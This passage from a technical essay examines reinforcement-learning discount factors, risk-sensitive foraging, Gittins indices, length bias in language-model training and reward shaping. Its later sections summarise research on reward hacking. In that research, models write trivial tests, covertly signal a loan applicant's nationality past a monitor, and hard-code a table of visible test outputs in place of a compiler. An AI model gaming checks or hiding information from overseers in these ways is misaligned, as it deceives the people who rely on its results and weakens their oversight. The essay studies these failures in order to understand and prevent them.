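This seems to be a weakness of the average criterion for practical tasks. An agent that ran forever would be wrong to give up an endless stream of points for a finite total, but no machine runs forever, and the loop also ranks higher only if it is perfectly safe. If every step of either course carries the same small chance $s$ of ending the task for some unrelated reason, both courses have a gain of 0 and the average cannot rank them. The expected total ranks them as discounting with $\gamma=1-s$ would, so with one-in-a-million failures, the attempts have the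 higher expected total once $s$ exceeds about 1 in 180 million.

Hutter notes that the real world contains irreversible losses, such as losing an arm, and warns that the policy obtained by letting $\gamma$ approach 1 can perform very poorly. The designer must then fix some $\gamma$ below 1 in advance, and Hutter asks "but how?" When ruin is possible, it is reasonable to base $\gamma$ on an estimate of how long the agent will run. A designer who expects a million steps has little reason to choose $\gamma$ based on what happens after 200 million.

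### Birds that may starve

For an animal that must find enough food by dusk to survive the night, variance can raise or lower the risk of ruin, depending on how much food it still needs. Suppose a bird has time for one more visit to a feeder. One feeder always gives 10 units of food, while the other gives 20 or nothing with equal chance. If the bird needs 8 more units, it will survive if it chooses the safe feeder but has only a 50% chance with the risky one. If it needs 12, it will die if it chooses the safe feeder, so the risky one is better because it gives the bird a 50% chance of survival.

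Under the *energy-budget rule*, which the biologist David Stephens set out in 1981, a forager should avoid risk when the safe option covers its needs and gamble when it doesn't. In terms of the certainty equivalent, $V$ is 0 below the amount needed to survive and 1 above it. By the same rule, an agent in the running example with 20 steps left should loop if it needs 15 points to meet its target and attempt the goal if it needs 30.

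Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam had published the first experiment a year earlier, using seven yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds. One feeding place always offered the same number of seeds, and the other offered a varying number with the same mean. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (2021), the birds were risk-averse when food was plentiful and risk-prone when it was scarce.

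Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, repeated the test with a related species in three series of aviary experiments. Caraco varied how long the birds had gone without food and how fast they could feed, but kept the mean of the variable reward equal to the constant one. Birds gaining energy faster than they needed for a full day and night preferred the constant reward, while those gaining it too slowly preferred the variable one. When intake just balanced their needs, they either preferred the constant reward or showed no preference, depending on the mean and variance. Because the means were equal, neither reward rate nor a simple total explains the change in preference.

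Most later experiments failed to find the switch that the rule predicts, and failures became more common over time. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* (2018) describes the rule's support from an extensive literature as weak. *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* (2011) reports the opposite of the prediction. Well-fed mice were indifferent between a safe and a risky supply of sugar solution, but became clearly risk-averse when deprived of food or water. According to the paper, this refutes the rule if being deprived counts as having a negative energy budget. It may not, since a hungry laboratory mouse isn't necessarily about to starve.

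Other results fit the rule only partly. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), when the next patch was close, rats spent less time in patches with variable rewards than in standard patches with the same average rate. When travel took longer, and food was therefore scarcer, the rats became indifferent. They tolerated risk more in the poorer environment, as the rule predicts, but never came to prefer risk.

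Part of the difficulty is that the simple rule has only one threshold. Houston and Rosenström describe an animal that needs a certain amount of food to survive the night and a larger amount to also reproduce. Suppose survival alone is worth 5 and survival with reproduction is worth 7. A safe option that ensures only survival is then worth 5, a moderate gamble that ensures survival and allows reproduction half the time is worth 6, and a larger gamble that brings either death or reproduction is worth 3.5. The moderate gamble is best, but a rule that only sorts animals into gamblers and non-gamblers can't predict that choice. Houston and Rosenström conclude that the field still lacks a simple general account of risk-sensitive foraging that the evidence supports.

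### The value of a trial

The juncos had to learn what each feeder offered before they could choose between them. An agent that doesn't know what reward an option gives may have a reason to try it even when its expected reward is low.

Suppose a known option pays $\lambda$ points per step, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. An untried option pays either 1 point on every step or 0 on every step, with equal chance, and a single trial reveals which. Staying with the known option is worth $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$. If the agent tries the other option, half the time it earns 1 point per step forever. Otherwise it loses one step and goes back, so the trial is worth

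$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}$$

The known option is therefore better when $\lambda > \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\gamma\lambda$, which gives

$$\lambda > \frac{1}{2-\gamma}$$

For an agent that considers only the current step, the threshold is 0.5, the mean reward of the untried option. The threshold rises to 0.909 at a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$ and to 0.990 at $\gamma=0.99$. An agent with $\gamma=0.99$ will therefore leave an option with a reward of 0.98 to try one with an expected reward of 0.5.

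If the agent instead has a deadline in $n$ steps, the same comparison gives a threshold of $n/(n+1)$. This equals the discounted threshold when $n$ is the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a deadline, though, the agent should make the trial immediately, while it has the most time to use what it learns, unlike the goal attempt in the ending task, which was best left until last.

In the running example, ignorance affects the value of the goal differently from luck. So far, each attempt has had an independent 50% chance of success, so with restarts the agent earns 5 points per step in the long run. Suppose instead that the goal either pays 200 points every time or never pays, and the agent considers both equally likely. The first attempt has the same expected prize, but if it fails, the agent can now return to the loop. The agent therefore has an equal chance of earning 10 points per step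 or 1 in the long run, an average of 5.5. At $\gamma=0.99$, this raises the value of attempting the goal from 453.7 points to 494.6.

### The Gittins index

The threshold $1/(2-\gamma)$ is a *Gittins index*, which John Gittins developed in the 1970s for *multi-armed bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, and learns about each only by trying it. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) quotes Peter Whittle's recollection that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts in the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany.

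Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the index of an option as the sure alternative that would leave the agent indifferent between trying the option and taking the alternative. In the example above, the sure alternative is a steady payment of $\lambda$ per step. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, give an equivalent definition as the largest ratio of discounted reward to discounted time:

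$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\gamma^{t-1}R_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\gamma^{t-1}\right]}$$

Here $\tau$ is the step after which the agent stops using the option, and it may depend on what the agent has seen. The best rule for the untried option is to stop after one step if it pays 0 and never stop if it pays 1. The expected discounted reward is then $\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$ and the expected discounted time is $\frac12+\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$. The ratio of reward to time is again $1/(2-\gamma)$. The index is therefore a reward rate that takes into account the agent's ability to drop the option as soon as it pays poorly.

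Gittins proved that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal under discounting, as long as the options are independent and only the chosen one changes. Each option therefore needs only one number, calculated without considering the others.

The index can favour a long shot over an option that looks better at first. In an example by Scully and Terenin, an agent already has an open box containing 10 points and can spend 1 point to open either of two closed boxes. Box 1 contains 14 points with probability 1/2, and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5. Each box is otherwise empty. The agent may open both but keeps the contents of only one box.

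If the agent could open only one box, box 1 would be the better choice, with an expected gain of 1 point compared with 0.6 for box 2. But if it can open both, starting with box 2 and opening box 1 only if box 2 is empty gives 11.4 points on average, while the reverse order gives 11.3. The index of box 1 is 12, because opening it just breaks even if the agent already has 12 points: $\tfrac12(14-12)=1$. The index of box 2 is 13, since $\tfrac15(18-13)=1$. Opening the box with the higher index first therefore gives the right order.

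### Settling for the worse option

An agent that follows the index can end up with the worse option forever. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a known option that gives a reward of 0.95, it never tries the other option, even though in half of cases that option would give 1. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) explains why the agent never reconsiders. If the agent learns nothing from repeating a known action, it faces the same choice with the same knowledge on the next step, so the same action is optimal again.

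Their argument requires bounded rewards. They also study a task in which the agent guesses ever longer sequences of numbers, and each correct extension multiplies the reward. In that task, neither an agent that stops exploring nor one that always explores is ever optimal.

When trials are noisy, the agent can also try the better option and give up on it after bad luck. In the example of the goal with restarts, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that each attempt succeeds half the time or that the goal is impossible. At $\gamma=0.99$, its best plan is to give up after four failures in a row and loop forever. If the goal is possible, this happens 1 time in 16, and the agent then earns 1 point per step instead of 5. At $\gamma=0.999$, it gives up after seven failures, so it makes this mistake only 1 time in 128.

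Fudenberg and He (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average loss per step from not knowing the best option shrinks to zero, whatever the truth is. This holds if the agent follows an optimal policy and its initial beliefs spread over all the possibilities without giving any of them too much or too little weight.

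They also show how impatience can keep a whole population on the worse option. Commuters choose between a road with a known delay of 1/2 and another where the chance of a delay of 1 equals the share of commuters using it. Newcomers expect this chance to be about 3/4. If their discount factor is below 1/3, everybody takes the known road forever, even though the other road is empty and would have no delay. When commuters are very patient, about half use each road.

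Even a patient agent can fail to find the better option if it has the wrong kind of beliefs. In another of their examples, option A always gives a reward of 1/2 and option B always gives 1, but the agent starts out 90% sure that A always gives 1/2 and B always gives 0. Any other reward from A would rule this out, so the agent keeps choosing A and waits for such a reward before it risks B. But A only ever gives 1/2, which makes the agent more certain each time that B gives 0, so it never tries B at any discount factor. This can happen only because the agent's beliefs link the two options. If its beliefs about A and B were independent, it would learn nothing about B from A's rewards and would have no reason to wait.

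Under average reward, a finite number of trials doesn't lower the agent's long-run rate. Trying the untried option once gives an expected rate of $(1+\lambda)/2$, which is higher than $\lambda$ for every $\lambda$ below 1. If trials are noisy, the agent should never give up completely, but it can make its attempts increasingly rare. An agent that has seen only failures could keep looping except at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, when it attempts the goal. If the goal is impossible, these attempts don't lower its reward rate. If the goal is possible, the agent eventually succeeds with probability 1 and can then pursue it at every opportunity.

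According to Jacko, optimal agents can fail to identify the better arm only when rewards are discounted, and the belief that they generally fail is a myth. Frank Kelly showed in 1981 that learning is complete without discounting. Jacko also describes a split among researchers, in which those who followed Gittins let the discount factor set the trade-off between learning and earning, while those who followed Herbert Robbins studied the long-run average and put finding the better arm first.

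A failed trial leaves the average reward unchanged only if the agent can recover from it. Suppose the untried option still has a 0.5 probability of giving a reward of 1 per step forever, but otherwise ends the task. Its expected rate is then 0.5, so the known option is better whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. The threshold is the same at every discount factor, because learning that the untried option is worse doesn't help an agent that can't return to the known one.

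## Discounting and length in language-model training

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses tasks with no loop to exploit. The model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the question plus the text so far. When the model stops or reaches a maximum length, a checker gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model earns nothing for repeating a paragraph. A survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, found that nearly all training frameworks set $\gamma=1$ and that few people have tried other values.

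With $\gamma=1$, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer, so length affects it only by changing accuracy or running into the token limit. The loop then corresponds to short answers that succeed less often, and the goal to long answers that succeed more often.

### A short answer against a long one

Suppose a model can write 100 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or write 1,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. If each token counts as a step, the discounted returns are $0.6\gamma^{99}$ and $0.9\gamma^{999}$.

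| γ | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.222 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.543 | 0.331 |
| 0.9999 | 0.594 | 0.814 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The two answers have equal discounted returns when $\gamma^{900}=2/3$, so the short answer has the higher return for $\gamma$ below about 0.99955. This threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of about 2,200 tokens, more than twice the length of the long answer. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.99, which is common in other kinds of reinforcement learning, would reduce the long answer's discounted return almost to zero.

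Discounting can change this ranking only because the answers differ in length. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that when every episode has the same length, discounting a final reward multiplies all returns by the same factor. If episodes can end early, discounting also favours earlier success. For episodes of at most $H$ steps, the discounted return understates the success probability by at most $\xi$ if $\gamma \ge (1-\xi)^{1/H}$. To keep the error within 0.01 for answers of up to 1,000 tokens, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.99999.

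Reward per token favours the short answer much more strongly, at 0.006 against 0.0009. This is the right measure when many questions share a fixed computing budget. With a million tokens and an unlimited supply of questions, the short style gives 6,000 correct answers and the long style 900. But if there are only 1,000 questions, the short style gets 600 right and leaves 900,000 tokens unused, while the long style gets 900 right, so the long style is better unless the spare tokens have another use. In general, the extra 900 tokens per question add 0.3 of a correct answer on average, so they are worth using if the value of a token is less than 1/3,000 of the value of a correct answer.

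Reward per token also doesn't penalize a wrong answer beyond the tokens it uses. A one-token guess that is right 10% of the time averages a reward of 0.1 per token, about 17 times as much as the short answer. Over a million tokens, such guesses produce 100,000 correct answers and 900,000 wrong ones, which is useless to anyone who can't tell them apart.

### Accuracy first, then length

A discount factor very close to 1 could shorten answers without making the model give up accuracy. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this happens. Let $p$ be the probability of success and $L$ the average length of a successful answer. Then

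$$V_\gamma = p\,\bigl[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr] + e$$

where the remainder $e$ is no larger than $\tfrac12(H-1)(H-2)(1-\gamma)^2$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the term in $L$ shrinks and differences in $p$ decide the ranking. Length matters only between policies with the same $p$. In the example above, ignoring the remainder puts the tie at 0.99964, close to the true 0.99955.

Ayoub and colleagues use this to prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy (one that is best for all $\gamma$ close enough to 1) has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers. Suppose the model could also reach 90% accuracy with 700 tokens. For any $\gamma$ between about 0.9993 and 1, that answer beats both others. The theorem does not restrict the length of wrong answers, which earn 0 however long they are.

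It also assumes that the model has only finitely many policies. A language model in training has infinitely many, because its probabilities can change by any amount. Suppose training can shorten a 1,000-token answer by $1000q$ tokens, for any small $q$, but doing so lowers accuracy by $q^2$. At $\gamma=0.9999$ and 90% initial accuracy, the discounted return is highest when the answer is about 45 tokens shorter and accuracy is 0.2 percentage points lower. A higher $\gamma$ makes the best cut smaller, but for any $\gamma$ below 1 the best cut still loses a little accuracy.

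Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by considering the model as they deploy it, always choosing the most probable token. If the text length is limited, there are finitely many such policies. But training adjusts the token probabilities, not the deployed policy directly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds the best policy. Their general bound on the required discount factor doesn't help in choosing it either, because the bound depends on the number of states, and here every possible partial text is a state.

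They therefore chose $\gamma$ by experiment. Their reward for a whole answer was

$$\gamma^{K} \times (\text{correctness}) + (\text{formatting})$$

where $K$ counts only the tokens in the reasoning part. When they discounted the entire response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised large changes from a recent copy of the model, since a model that shortens its answers too quickly can forget how to reason. Where shorter answers would have meant less training data, they adjusted the number of answers per question to compensate.

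| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
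| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.2 points. The gains on AMC and AIME are probably partly noise, because these competitions have few questions. For each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues reported whichever discounted setting gave the shortest answers while matching the undiscounted model's training accuracy. The table therefore shows that a suitable $\gamma$ exists, but one chosen in advance might not work as well.

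They also varied $\gamma$ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Lower values reliably shortened the answers, but discounting too strongly could reduce accuracy, as in the example of the short and long answers.

### Discounting an agent's turns

Agents that use software work in turns, each consisting of a tool call and a response. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer applications. Their method rewards each turn for the progress it makes on the task. They compared $\gamma=1$ with $\gamma=0.95$ per turn and found that discounting lowered the task completion rate by about 3 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 10 for the 9-billion and 13 for the 35-billion. With the largest model, GiGPO, an existing method that uses 0.95 by default, completed 57% of tasks with discounting and 74% without it.

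Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". An extra turn, whatever it does, reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards by 5%. When every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in more than 90% of cases. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with $\gamma=1$, this happened in 5% to 16% of cases.

The discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$ discounted later rewards much more steeply than the factors that preserve accuracy in theory. It gives an effective horizon of 20 turns, but the 9-billion-parameter model trained without discounting averaged 31 turns on hard tasks. Discounting cut the average to 24 turns and reduced success from 19.4% to 9.8%.

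The discounted criterion alone doesn't seem to explain this loss. If we use the average number of turns as a rough guide and count only the final reward, the longer attempts still have a higher discounted return, about $0.194\times0.95^{30.2}=0.041$ against $0.098\times0.95^{23.1}=0.030$ for the shorter ones.

A more likely explanation is that the model learns to be brief on easy tasks and becomes brief on hard ones too. Ma and colleagues also tried discounting only the tasks where every sampled attempt had succeeded, which must mostly have been easier ones. With the same model, success on hard tasks still fell, from 19.4% to 15.4%. The 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

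A high discount factor can also make an agent take too many steps if the training method rewards exploration. *Learning to Explore* (2026) varied $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1 in such a method. The agents took more steps as $\gamma$ rose, and when it was near 1, they collected redundant information that interfered with their decisions. Very low values removed most of the incentive to explore.

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that discounting is impractical for language models, even if $\gamma$ gradually rises to 1 during training, because it suppresses the reward at the end of the response. This objection is strong at $\gamma=0.99$, but at $\gamma=0.9999$ a reward after 1,000 tokens keeps about 90% of its value. Ayoub and colleagues' results also suggest that mild discounting can work.

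Some methods discount something other than the reward. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, reduce a token's influence on training when the model was uncertain at that point or earlier, but leave the reward for the answer unchanged. The differences in accuracy between their methods were within the margin of error. They report steadier training for the larger of two models, but their table gives the same variance at both model sizes for two of the three methods, which looks like a copying error.

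### Dividing the training loss by length

Even with $\gamma=1$, the training formula can affect answer length. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and calculates an *advantage* for each one, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO averages this effect over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so an answer $y$ with $|y|$ tokens and advantage $A$ contributes $A/|y|$ per token.

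A short correct answer therefore gets stronger reinforcement per token than a long correct one, and a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short wrong one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that this encourages short correct answers and long wrong ones. In its experiments, a simpler training method with a similar structure also produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones.

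This can have the opposite effect to maximising reward per token. Suppose half the sampled answers are the short ones from the example and half are the long ones, so the average reward is 0.75. Leaving out the standard deviation, which is the same for the whole group, a short answer contributes $0.25/100$ per token if correct and $-0.75/100$ if wrong. At 60% accuracy, that averages $-0.0015$. A long answer averages $+0.00015$, so training shifts towards the long answers, whereas maximising reward per token would favour the short ones.

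If length made no difference to accuracy, both averages would be zero and the two effects would cancel. The bias matters more once the text has already gone right or wrong and the model only has to decide when to stop:

| What training maximises | If the answer is certain to be right | If the answer is certain to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | no preference | no preference |
| Discounted reward | stop sooner | no preference |
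| Reward per token over many tasks | stop sooner | stop sooner |
| GRPO's averaged objective | stop sooner | continue longer |

In a well-known result, the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, grew steadily longer during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the bias from dividing by length may have caused part of this growth. The paper found the same division in many public implementations of PPO, an older training method, and suggests that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text has the same length and dividing by it is harmless.

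*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that the bias should lengthen answers most on hard training sets, where most attempts are wrong. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO. This fits the explanation, but harder questions could also make answers both longer and more often wrong.

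The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), correct and incorrect answers usually balance each other within a GRPO update, so the bias has little effect. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that accepts or rejects updates for whole answers. When *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison of training on correct and incorrect answers using a version of GRPO that reduces the bias, the overall pattern stayed the same. Another method, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight.

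### When the reasoning disappears

Training can shorten answers even when nobody discounts the reward. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts and accounts broke the company's policies. When the reward depended on the final label, the written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the models eventually gave almost empty explanations followed by "True" or "False".

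The reward didn't directly favour this brevity, because a correct label earned the same with or without an explanation. If the explanation doesn't improve accuracy, both responses have the same expected undiscounted return, and any bias in the training method can determine which the model learns. Yes-or-no questions are also easy to answer correctly without reasoning. Liu and colleagues adopted a GSPO-style correction to reduce the length bias, but *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that GSPO doesn't remove it.

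The collapse also made the models look more truthful. The measured rate of factual errors fell, mainly because shorter explanations contained fewer statements to check.

Liu and colleagues then added rewards for keeping to a target length and for reasoning that met written criteria. On one task, the two rewards together raised the F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms, from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another. The length reward alone helped only the second model. The confidence intervals overlap, but the results suggest that better-reasoned answers could have scored higher on the original label reward too. If so, training settled on the short labels without learning the better alternative, much as Çağatan and Zhao's models settled on the loop.

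### A horizon of one step

Shortening the horizon can also prevent exploits that depend on later rewards. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training credits each action with its own reward and those that follow, but MONA sets $\gamma=0$, so only the immediate reward counts. To make the agent plan ahead, an overseer adds an approval reward based on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. An action here is a whole response or tool call, so the model can still write a long answer as a single action.

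This removes the incentive to use one step to set up an exploit in a later one. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three environments:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The test-writing reward checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on hidden tests.
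- **Loan decisions.** The model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA reached about the best score possible without that information.
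- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent on a small board earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in both and collect the reward twice.

The third environment allows a direct test of the horizon's effect. When return is undiscounted, the second box is worth up to 100 extra steps, but the agent must look far enough ahead to include it. With accurate approval, the agent did the intended task at a horizon of one step and began to block the camera at longer horizons. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent failed at the task with very short horizons, but at an intermediate horizon it still performed well without blocking the camera.

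Myopia doesn't prevent an exploit that gives reward immediately. In the running example, an agent with $\gamma=0$ takes the loop because the loop earns 1 point now and starting a goal attempt earns nothing. To change that, the overseer would have to add more than 1 point of approval for starting the attempt. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that writes code to recognise each test and return the expected output. MONA can't prevent this exploit because it takes only one step.

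The approval must also not depend on what happens afterwards. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on decisions by a fixed copy of the model. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and the exploit returned.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can still detect and fix most exploits.

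The language-model tests had only two steps, and the authors had designed all three environments to contain an exploit. In the loan task, they once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They suggest the model already tended to avoid the subject before training, which makes the experiment weaker evidence that monitoring taught it to conceal its reasoning.

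### Long tasks and long horizons

If longer horizons allow more exploits, longer tasks might too. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how coding agents do on 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Zhao and colleagues treat the difference between the two pass rates as a measure of how far the agents exploited the visible tests.

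All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the task. The abstract says it grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, while the main text gives 27 points for the 90th percentile (the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded). The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2=0.21$).

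In the most blatant case, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler made a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program around the agent kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

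Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed together. For example, a database could join tables and group rows but not do both in one query. The gap is therefore partly due to the difficulty of building a large program, not just to exploitation in the usual sense. Letting the agent see tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task.

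Zhao and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results don't show how the optimisation horizon affects exploits. Task length is the amount of work needed to finish, while the horizon is how far ahead rewards count towards the credit an action gets in training. MONA can train an agent on a long task with a horizon of one step, and ordinary training can use a horizon that covers the whole of a two-step task. Separating the two effects would require training agents with different horizons on tasks of the same length, then repeating the comparison at other lengths.

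## Changing the reward so that the loop stops paying

Under MONA, an overseer can give the goal attempt enough approval to outweigh a 1-point loop. A designer can also keep the criterion and change the reward function, so that no one has to judge each action. Several such changes are in use, and they differ in what the designer has to know beforehand. Some seem to remove the loop but leave the ranking unchanged.

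### A charge for every step

The simplest change is to deduct $c$ points on every step until the task ends. In the ending task, the loop then earns $1-c$ points per step, and an immediate attempt earns an expected $100-20c$ in all. Suppose the agent may also quit at the start for 0 points. Total return over unlimited time then gives:

| Charge per step | Loop forever | Attempt at once | Quit | Best choice |
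|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +∞ | 90 | 0 | loop |
| 2 | −∞ | 60 | 0 | attempt |
| 4 | −∞ | 20 | 0 | attempt |
| 6 | −∞ | −20 | 0 | quit |

The attempt is best exactly when $c$ is between 1 and 5. These limits are the reward rates of the loop and the attempt. For a loop that pays $r$ per step and an attempt that takes $T$ steps and pays $R$ with probability $p$, the condition is

$$r < c < \frac{pR}{T}$$

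A charge in this range also stops the agent from postponing the goal. With a deadline, or a planning window of at least 20 steps, the agent used to gain a point by looping once more before attempting the goal. It now loses $c-1$ points by doing so, so it attempts the goal immediately.

Average-reward methods also subtract a constant rate from the reward at each step, but the best rate they could learn in the ending task is the loop's 1 point per step, so the designer has to set a higher one. Like any constant shift in the rewards, this subtraction changes the ranking of policies only if the task can end.

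The designer therefore needs to know roughly how much reward the loop and the goal each yield per step. The goal's rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the agent's skill. With a charge of 3 per step, attempting the goal is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds more than 30% of the time. A half-trained agent that succeeds 20% of the time would lose 20 points on average, so it does better to quit, and then it gets no more practice. With a charge of 1.1, the same agent would gain 18 points on average. But a charge that low would not deter the agent from a second loop, unknown to the designer, that yields 1.5 per step.

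An agent can quit by any quick way of ending the episode, such as the pit in Knox and Stone's last experiment, even if no one intended it as a way to quit.

Discounting at $\gamma=0.99$ shifts the limits, so the attempt is best for charges between about 0.21 and 4.54. At the lower limit, the loop still earns a net 0.79 points per step, but the attempt catches up because the two returns were already close without the charge (82.6 points for the attempt and 100 for the loop).

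### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Designers often add small rewards for progress because an agent may otherwise take a very long time to find the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm did this in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

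Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of states. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal pays 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together earn $2-1=1$ point, and the agent can repeat them forever.

The cure is to take back the 3 points when the agent moves away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

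$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

Over $N$ steps, the added rewards form a telescoping sum. The potential of every state along the way enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends are left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

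With discounting and bounded potentials, the first term on the right vanishes as $N$ grows. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

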